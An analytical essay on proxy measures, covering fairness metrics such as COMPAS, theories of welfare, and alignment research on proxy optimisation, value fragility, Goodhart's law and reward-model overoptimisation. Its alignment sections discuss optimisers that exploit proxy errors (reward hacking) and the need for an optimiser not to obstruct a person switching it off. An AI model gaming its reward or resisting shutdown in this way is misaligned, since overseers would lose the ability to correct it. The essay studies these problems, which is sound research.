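Fairness is harder to test because people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether a system is fair. A well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true of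 the same data, and that the equal accuracy led to the disparity ProPublica had found.

The dispute involves three quantities:

- Precision: the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend.
- False positive rate: the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates as high risk.
- False negative rate: the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool rates as low risk.

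A designer could define fairness as equality between groups in any of these. They are linked by the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffends, but only a fifth of group B does.

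| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool rates 80% of the people who reoffend as high risk, which is 400 in group A and 160 in group B. Its precision is 0.8, so one in five of its high-risk ratings is wrong, which is 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. Group A has 500 people who don't reoffend and group B has 800, so the tool wrongly rates 20% of them as high risk in group A and 5% in group B. Someone who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B.

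The designer can remove this difference only by creating another one. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision would allow only 25 mistakes, and therefore 100 correct high-risk ratings. The tool would then miss 80% of those who reoffend in group A but 20% in group B. The designer could instead set both kinds of error at 20% in both groups. In group B, the tool would then rate 160 people as high risk wrongly and 160 correctly. A high-risk rating would mean an 80% chance of reoffending in group A but a 50% chance in group B.

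In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The false negative rate was also lower for black defendants, which widened the gap further.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no ratings. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction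 is perfect.

The reason is that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If y is the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't, then:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

x must equal 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 50%, and a quarter of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 20%. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means that everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all hold approximately unless one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The result also applies to a judge who estimates the risks without software.

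### What the disagreement is about

According to Jacobs and Wallach, ProPublica and Northpointe had different ideas of fairness. Equal precision means that a high-risk rating has the same meaning for everyone, while equal error rates mean that the groups are equally exposed to mistakes. More data would not show which matters more. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting the debate in mathematics because this hides a choice between values from the people that choice affects.

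Which error matters also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova mentions a risk score that American federal courts use to direct efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score can bring help instead of a harsher penalty. If the help is useful, people who needed it but got low scores have the grievance, so one would compare false negative rates. In sentencing, the more obvious grievance is a false positive.

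Part of the dispute is still about measurement. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but the police don't catch everyone and sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and the police arrest all of those people in group A but only 40% of them in group B. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 20%, and the three measures will conflict as they do in the table, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Better data would remove that conflict. Jacobs and Wallach therefore go slightly too far when they write that the debate is really about different understandings of fairness. They themselves criticise the use of arrests as a measure of crime.

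All three measures also leave out much of what people mean by fairness, such as whether defendants can see or contest their scores. A rival approach, individual fairness, requires similar treatment for similar people. But this requires a measure of how similar two people are, and people disagree about that too.

### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers disagree about welfare, and their disagreement affects which features a designer should record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes the standard division of welfare theories into three kinds.

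| Account | What makes a life go well | Features one might record |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure than pain | How people feel at various times of day |
| Desire theories | Getting what one wants | People's aims, and whether the world matches them |
| Objective lists | Goods such as knowledge and friendship | Education, friendships, control over one's own life |

Nozick's experience machine gives someone the experience of writing a great novel while they are merely plugged in. Their feelings are excellent, but they wanted to write a novel and haven't, and the friends they seem to have are not real. A designer who recorded only feelings would give this life a very high score. Some hedonists accept that result, and the Encyclopedia warns against dismissing them too quickly.

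Income doesn't appear in the table. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same means. A wheelchair user may have to spend much more than a neighbour to get around the city, so the two can have very unequal lives on the same income.

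Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives avoids this problem but creates others. Sen also argued that people who have lived with deprivation for years may lower their hopes and report that they are content. Someone can also be satisfied because of a false belief, for example that their business partner is honest. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that treating life satisfaction as welfare amounts to a desire theory about how a person wants their life as a whole to go. If so, a designer who picks a life satisfaction survey because it seems neutral has chosen one of the disputed accounts of welfare.

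Revealed choice infers what is good for people from what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes its popularity partly to convenience, since economists can observe choices, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure and to compare between people. But people choose among the options they know. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may stay in the monastery because he has no idea what working as a cook or gardener would be like. In another, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone takes an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and always available, so the desire is fulfilled every day, but it's hard to see how this makes the addict's life better.

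### What statistical tests can't settle

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept construct validation in theory but object to how well-being researchers practise it. One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used five-item questionnaire. Its creators compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from long interviews and found a correlation of 0.43. That is adequate by the field's standards, but it means the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in the scores. The ratings also covered how active people remained and how far they directed their own learning, which is not obviously the same as being satisfied.

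The larger problem is that nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, so two measures can both pass the tests and still give different results. Answers to questions about life as a whole correlate more closely with material prosperity, while answers to questions about feelings correlate more closely with whether people were treated with respect the day before and had friends to count on. Some researchers prefer the whole-life questions because the answers vary more with income and good government. But this assumes that welfare depends heavily on income and good government, which is part of what the measures were supposed to find out. Alexandrova and Haybron suggest that if hedonism is true, the right conclusion may be that welfare doesn't depend much on them.

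Alexandrova and Haybron also criticise PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire that asks people whether they feel alert or attentive but not whether they feel joyful, sad or stressed. Its creators began with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to discard those that added little, without asking which moods matter most to a good life. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to test for "normative validity" too, which requires a measure to respect what is important about its construct. The essay *Is Well-being a Number?* similarly argues that the usual tests turn a philosophical problem into a technical one and hide the value judgements. Jacobs and Wallach make much the same complaint about the mathematics of fairness. The essay nevertheless holds that a science of well-being can be both value-laden and objective.

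A practical reply is that an imperfect index can still rank the clear cases. Alexandrova and Haybron themselves grant that PANAS is useful and may be a reasonable measure of well-being. Consider four made-up residents, scored from 0 to 10 on each account of welfare:

| Resident | Pleasure | Desires fulfilled | Knowledge and friendship | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 9 | 60,000 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8,000 |
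| Carla | 7 | 3 | 4 | 30,000 |
| Dan | 4 | 6 | 6 | 45,000 |

Every account of welfare ranks Ana first and Ben last. Of the six pairs, only the order of Carla and Dan depends on which account is right, and ranking by income orders the other five pairs correctly. If the city only wants to find people like Ben, it may not have to decide what welfare is.

I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't go very far.

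If Ana retires with an income of 5,000 and lives on her savings, ranking by income puts her below Ben, although every account of welfare still puts her well above him. This may be clear to someone who knows Ana but not to an official who sees only her income. A ranking also doesn't show how much better off one person is than another, which the city needs to know if a tax schedule helps some residents and harms others.

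### How alignment research handles the question

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on AI value alignment from 2016 to 2024 to find out what the field takes values to be. It reports that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat values as measurable and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. In 91%, the researchers don't identify whose values they mean. Without a definition of the construct, nobody can check whether a measure covers all of it.

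The review's own measurements deserve the same scrutiny. It reports around 85% agreement between its annotators, but the figures in its table average about 70%, perhaps because the annotators later resolved some disagreements. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values. Two people answering "no" at random 79% of the time would agree 67% of the time, so the review's 79% figure is rough. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is even weaker, because the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

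The sample also favours work on preferences, because Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The researchers recommend learning from anthropology, which describes values in the settings where people hold them. That would help a designer choose features for a particular community, but would make one function for everybody harder to defend.

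Evaluations of language models have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters (2025)* reviewed 445 benchmarks. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap (2026)*, more than half relied on a contested definition or had none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. Users have no good reason to rely on a benchmark whose developers never showed that it was valid. It may still be valid, though, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes a little too far in concluding that these gaps make many benchmarks largely useless or misleading.

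Some measurements are too unreliable for the question of validity to arise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment (2026)* examines claims, based on answers to survey questions, that language models have the values of a particular culture. For a large share of the combinations of model and question, the answers are too unreliable to support any such claim. Even consistent answers wouldn't be enough, since a model could answer consistently for reasons unrelated to what the questions measure in people. Similarly, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment (2026)* points out that a language model acting as a judge may consistently prefer a certain style of answer that is no better than the alternatives.

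When researchers test validity, they often test only convergent validity, which is whether a score agrees with other measures of the same concept. *Validating LLMs in social science (2026)* found this pattern in studies that use language models to measure social concepts, along with eight measurement tasks that had no reported validation. Dong and colleagues also tested agreement when they compared their automated judge with psychologists. Evidence that a score predicts behaviour elsewhere is harder to get. *Beyond Value Benchmarks (2026)*, which compares how people and language models organise their values, leaves the link to harms and real moral decisions to future work. To get such evidence for a privacy score, researchers would have to track high-scoring and low-scoring agents in ordinary use and count how often each group disclosed something it shouldn't have.

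## What optimisation does to the features a proxy leaves out

Suppose the city measures welfare by income, and its software starts raising incomes by whatever means work. A resident who ends up working eighty hours a week earns more but has less free time and friendship, which the measure leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising a measure that covers only part of what people care about makes them worse off.

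The model represents a state as a list of L attributes, each a number measuring something people want more of. True utility depends on all L attributes and rises whenever any of them rises. Proxy utility depends on only a smaller number, J, of them and rises with each of those. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The optimiser changes the state gradually, and the model assumes only that it respects the constraint and eventually maximises the proxy. Nobody can fake the attributes in the proxy, and the optimiser reads them without error, so any harm comes only from leaving out the other attributes.

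### A recommender that omits two attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the example requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

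The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. The paper gives no starting numbers, but suppose that the attributes are 1, 1, 7 and 7, in the order above. Their squares add up to exactly 100, so revenue and engagement can rise only if diversity or well-being falls. If the first two rise together and the last two fall together, the system passes through these states:

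| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, optimising the proxy also raises true utility, which reaches 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 0.14 and lowering true utility by 1.86.

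The trade-off changes because each attribute uses resources equal to its square. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget of 100, while raising one from 7 to 8 uses 15. At the start, a small sacrifice of diversity therefore allows a large increase in revenue, but by the third row a small increase in revenue requires a large sacrifice of diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. Here it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value, which is 0.5 for revenue at the start and about 0.07 for diversity. A designer who could see all four attributes would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), where the two sensitivities are equal, but optimising the proxy continues past that point because the proxy omits diversity.

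Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot every pair of attributes the designers could choose, and true utility eventually falls below its starting level in each case. This result depends on the starting state, however. Optimising any proxy that sums two attributes leads to a final utility of 14.14, so a system that began at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12 and most of its budget unused, would end up better off.

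### How far the omitted attributes fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that if the state converges as the optimiser raises the proxy, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound (Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were still above that bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

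Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes an informal version of the same idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this happens. It doesn't imply that the final state is bad, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable.

Theorem 2 concerns how bad things can get. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good is compact. In this model, that means the set doesn't go on forever in any direction, so someone who keeps changing the world in one direction will either run out of resources or make things worse than that level.

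If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually brings true utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, an optimiser can raise at least one incomplete proxy as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in a familiar case, where attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, each attribute has a cost that never shrinks to nothing, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

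The recommender example can't show unlimited loss, because its attributes stop at zero and true utility stops at 14.14. It doesn't quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it does. Their model requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the recommender, resource use depends on the squares of the attributes, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use up resources and wouldn't help the optimiser.

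A different constraint removes the lower limit on the attributes the proxy omits. Suppose true utility is again the sum of four attributes, but the sum of their exponentials (e raised to the power of each attribute) cannot exceed 4. The system starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), which is exactly at this limit, and the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes.

| Each omitted attribute | Proxy utility | True utility |
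|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −5 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
| −100 | 1.39 | −198.61 |

The proxy can never rise above 1.39, and it has gained nearly all of that by the time the omitted attributes reach −5. Lowering them further to −100 adds less than 0.01 to the proxy and reduces true utility by another 190. True utility doesn't improve even at first, because the starting state was already the best one.

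### When an omission does no harm

These results hold only when the attributes compete for resources. Suppose that users leave the site when the community deteriorates, so that revenue can't rise unless well-being does. Lowering well-being then frees no resources that the system can turn into revenue, and a system that optimises revenue will protect well-being as a means to it. Good things can also be by-products; a reply to the forum post *On the fragility of values* notes that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. But well-being is protected only while revenue depends on it. If the system finds a way to keep unhappy users on the site, it can trade their well-being for more revenue.

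The same reply argues that a proxy can safely leave out things people value only as means, since they were never part of true utility. It suggests autonomy as a likely example, but many people would say they value autonomy for its own sake. The argument therefore only helps a designer who already knows which things people value only as means.

Omitting an attribute is also harmless if trading it for the one in the proxy never lowers true utility. In an example from Neth, two attributes x and y can add up to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Moving a unit from x to y always gains 1, so the best state gives everything to y, and optimising a proxy that contains only y leads there. The designer has to pick the right attribute, though, because optimising a proxy that contains only x would take a system from the best state, with a utility of 10, to one with a utility of 5.

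Lower bounds on the attributes can also keep a bad proxy from reducing utility. In another of Neth's examples, the attributes are happiness and beauty, and true utility is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty cannot exceed 20. Optimising a proxy that contains only happiness leads to a state with no beauty and a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if both attributes started at 3, for a utility of 6, but a small gain if both started at 2, for a utility of 4. The condition in Theorem 2 holds in both cases, so Neth considers it too weak to explain when optimising a proxy makes people worse off.

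In another respect, Neth finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any true utility that has a limit on how bad things can get. We can rescale utility in the happiness example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The condition then fails, yet the optimiser still sacrifices all the beauty. Unlimited loss is a special case of a more ordinary problem. By Theorem 1, the omitted attributes all end at their minimum, so the optimiser misses the best states whenever those states keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. Neth builds a condition called Balance on this idea. Missing the best state is less serious than ending up worse off than at the start, as the world that began at (2, 2) shows.

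Finally, the theorems describe what happens in the long run and give no rate. In the recommender, an optimiser that stops while the proxy is between 2 and 14 leaves people at least as well off as at the start. That is a wide margin for a system with a limited budget or a cautious owner. But you can't tell from the proxy's value alone when the margin runs out, and a more powerful optimiser reaches that point sooner.

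### Two remedies and their price

The more direct remedy is to stop the optimiser from changing anything the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes do not change, and the others count as much in the proxy as in true utility, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

In the recommender, this remedy keeps true utility at 16, although 20 is possible. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves 2 units of the budget for revenue and engagement, which already use those 2 units. The remedy is also hard to carry out, because someone has to make the optimiser preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to limit how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do robustly.

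Their other remedy is for a person to inspect the state at regular intervals and either give the optimiser a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because before the first inspection an optimiser could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, which would still raise the proxy. Only switching the system off immediately would rule out a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy.

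The person can then use Theorem 3 to choose the attributes. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and weighs them as true utility does, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close to where it was. The person can repeat this choice at each inspection. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities, so the designers' original proxy was the right one to start with, and it remains right until the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), when the person has to step in.

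To know that the system has reached that point, the person has to know that diversity and well-being have fallen to 5. The designers left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, so the remedy requires some of the information they lacked. It may require less than writing down a complete utility function would, since the person only has to compare sensitivities at each inspection. The optimiser must also change the world slowly compared with the inspections, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to replace the proxy or switch the optimiser off.

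The guarantee can also end before the system reaches the best state, because it holds only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. At (3, 3, 3, 8.5), for instance, the first three attributes are tied, and no choice of two is certain to help. True utility there is 17.5, well short of 20.

Combining the two remedies solves this. The person puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, the optimiser holds everything else fixed, and the process repeats. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the proxy might contain revenue and diversity. The optimiser moves them to 5, which gives (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Engagement is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and moving those two to 5 gives the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state under their assumptions. But it needs an optimiser that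 can hold attributes fixed and a person who can compare all the sensitivities, and the person still has to put well-being into the proxy at the second step.

### How fragile value is

The theorems formalise an older, broader claim. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that unless goals that inherit human morals in reliable detail shape the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility more generally, as the tendency of slightly different value systems to lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. That definition would cover people as well as machines, including two people who disagree a little about how to weigh equality against privacy.

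Yudkowsky thinks that losing a single dimension of value could ruin the future. The effect of losing one depends on how the dimensions combine. In the recommender, where utility is a sum, the state with no diversity and no well-being is still worth 14.1 out of a possible 20. If utility were the product of the four attributes, the same state would be worth nothing. *On the fragility of values* takes the middle position that values are reasonably robust once they are fully specified as a utility function, but fragile while people are still defining them.

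*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attribute model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Its theorem applies when the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, and it concerns efficient states, those in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For each efficient state, some proxy of this kind leads an unlimited optimiser to that state, or as close to it as possible. So even when a proxy includes every attribute, people can end up as badly off as in the worst efficient state.

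In the recommender, the worst efficient state is (10, 0, 0, 0), where all the resources go to revenue and true utility is 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore do more damage than one that omits two. The table shows which state an unlimited optimiser would reach under different weights.

| Weights on revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
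| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2) | 19.0 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7) | 15.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 1,000, 1, 1, 1 | (10.0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 10.0 |

A designer who gets the weights wrong by a factor of two loses only 5% of the achievable utility. Errors of a factor of ten are serious, and the worst results require an absurd weighting. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but they don't show that designers are likely to choose them. The harm is also limited, because the proxy rises with every attribute and so the optimiser never ends in a state if another possible state is better in some respect and worse in none. It can reach the worst state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, and the recommender's doesn't. The recommender's worst state is (0, 0, 0, 0), which doesn't maximise any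 proxy of this kind.

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere, but they don't divide value into attributes. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combined settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees with people about the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so with enough optimising power it will cause the crash every time.

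More generally, if people consider no state perfect, one wrong value is enough for a catastrophe, no matter how many states there are. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so a proxy could value 99.9999% of them correctly and still lead to the worst one. When some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state and one other. With a continuous range of states, catastrophic proxies exist however small the permitted errors are. The proof adds a narrow spike to the true values at the worst state.

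These are also existence proofs, and Cross and colleagues concede that the spike isn't a natural function for an agent to learn. If a single random error makes one state look perfect when no other does, the optimiser will find that state wherever it is, and people get a state picked at random. On the railway, this would be worth 0.5 on average instead of 0.9. Among a million states, the error would rarely land on the worst one, but having more states doesn't make such an error less harmful on average. Cross and colleagues suggest looking at designs that don't maximise, such as quantilizers, which choose among a top share of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

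Marklund and colleagues do make a claim about nearly all proxies of practical size. They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is an agent that acts at random, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and harms nobody. The other is a highly capable agent with a random objective, which rearranges the world into something people probably have no use for. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t between the two. They then calculate how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

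minimum number of bits = D ÷ a

D = t × log₂(t/r) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − r))

Here a is the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The number r is the average true reward an agent achieves with the best random objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The designer has to fix the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent can attain, so the objective needs something like a long list of safe outcomes that the agent can go down until it finds an attainable one.

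Suppose that t is 0.5, r is 0.01, and even the easiest outcome has an attainability of one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is a lot of information about preferences but not an impossible amount.

Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is much larger. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid, where an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how many bits it takes to single out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough. Their figure could still be right, because most conceivable sequences of data are noise and the share of outcomes that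 are safe could be extremely small. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends largely on that share, which the theorem doesn't give.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a blackout a minute longer. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group share a reward, so an agent that learns the reward of one knows the reward of them all. They argue that this barely helps, because a whole group may be no easier to attain than its members. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent might nearly always be able to reach some future in which the power stays on, even if it could almost never bring about a particular one. If a group's attainability is near 1, the large multiplier disappears.

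Marklund and colleagues don't need to assume that attributes compete for resources, or that true utility can fall forever, since their rewards stay between −1 and 1. Their result covers every fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one that mentions everything people care about. But they drop the assumptions that make Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model plausible, namely that more of each attribute is always better and that similar states have similar values. The newer theorem therefore doesn't generalise the older one, and someone who rejects the newer theorem's independence assumption can still accept that omitted attributes tend to fall.

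Both also find that moderate optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective and some degree of restraint let the agent do better than the random baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires only that some of the best random policies sometimes turn out better than others. In the recommender, the corresponding point is (5, 5, 5, 5). A designer can't work out from the law how much restraint to apply, and restraint also limits what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues hope that an agent which keeps learning people's preferences while it works could avoid this limit, but they leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

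## When the proxy is correlated with the value but not identical to it

Suppose the city gives up on income and measures welfare with a survey that covers everything residents care about. The proxy now omits nothing, but people make mistakes when they answer, so the scores are only correlated with welfare. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising such a proxy can go wrong, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

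- Regressional: the proxy contains error, so picking the highest score partly means picking the largest error. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the value in ordinary states but not in extreme ones. If the longer answers in a set of examples are always better, a program may conclude that a fifty-page answer is better still.
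- Causal: the feature goes along with the value but doesn't produce it. If richer neighbourhoods have both more restaurants and more contented residents, subsidising restaurants may not make anyone more contented.
- Adversarial: people or programs game the measure. Some universities have rejected their best applicants in order to look more selective.

The city's deposit tax involved two of these, because the search went beyond the tax schedules anyone had tried and residents moved their money out of deposits and into paintings.

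### Selecting on noise

Suppose the city ranks many tax schedules by survey score, and each score is the schedule's true value plus an independent error. Value and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case, which simplifies to:

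expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

A schedule with a score of 4 therefore has an expected value of 4 × 1/(1 + 1), or 2, and the other half of its score is expected to be error. A value of 4 with no error is possible, but a value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely.

This is disappointing but harmless, because expected value still rises with the score. If all the scores are equally reliable, the top-scoring schedule is the best choice. If they aren't, the city can discount each score before comparing them. A schedule that scored 3 in a larger survey, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected value of 2.4 and beats the one that scored 4. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four mechanisms to deal with.

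It is much worse if huge errors are more common than the bell curve allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors that are independent of the value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. They prove that if one accepts only options above some score and keeps raising the bar, the expected value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors that have the same standard deviation. (I calculated it for a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

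| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 10 is about 18,000 times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 10 as from a value of 5 and an error of 5. Roughly one schedule in 4,500 scores above 10, so a search through many thousands will find some. The city would do better to stop at a schedule that scores 3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated where proxy scores are highest.

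Light tails don't guarantee success either, because the error may depend on the value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only schedules with a value between −1 and 1 have any error, and that error is normal and averages zero. Very high scores then nearly always belong to these mediocre schedules when they have large errors. The paper gives the limit of the expected value as 0, but it should be 1, because a schedule at the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error than the others to reach a given score. The city still can't get a schedule that is better than mediocre by searching harder.

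### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers often try to limit such failures by penalising the optimiser for departing from a reference policy, a way of behaving that they already find acceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then train a language model to maximise:

proxy reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

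The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities P are from the reference policy's probabilities Q. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over the possible responses. For example, generating 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives a divergence of about 1.8. β sets the size of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a response with an error of 1,000 once in a billion times, and one with an error of a million once in a billion billion times. A policy that produces the first kind once in 1,000 responses gains about 1 in average proxy reward, with a divergence of 0.013. A policy that produces the second kind once in 100,000 responses gains about 10, with a divergence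 of only 0.0003. The second policy gains more with less divergence because the error is so large that the response can be rare and still raise the average. The other 99,999 responses are the same as before, so the policy's true value has barely changed.

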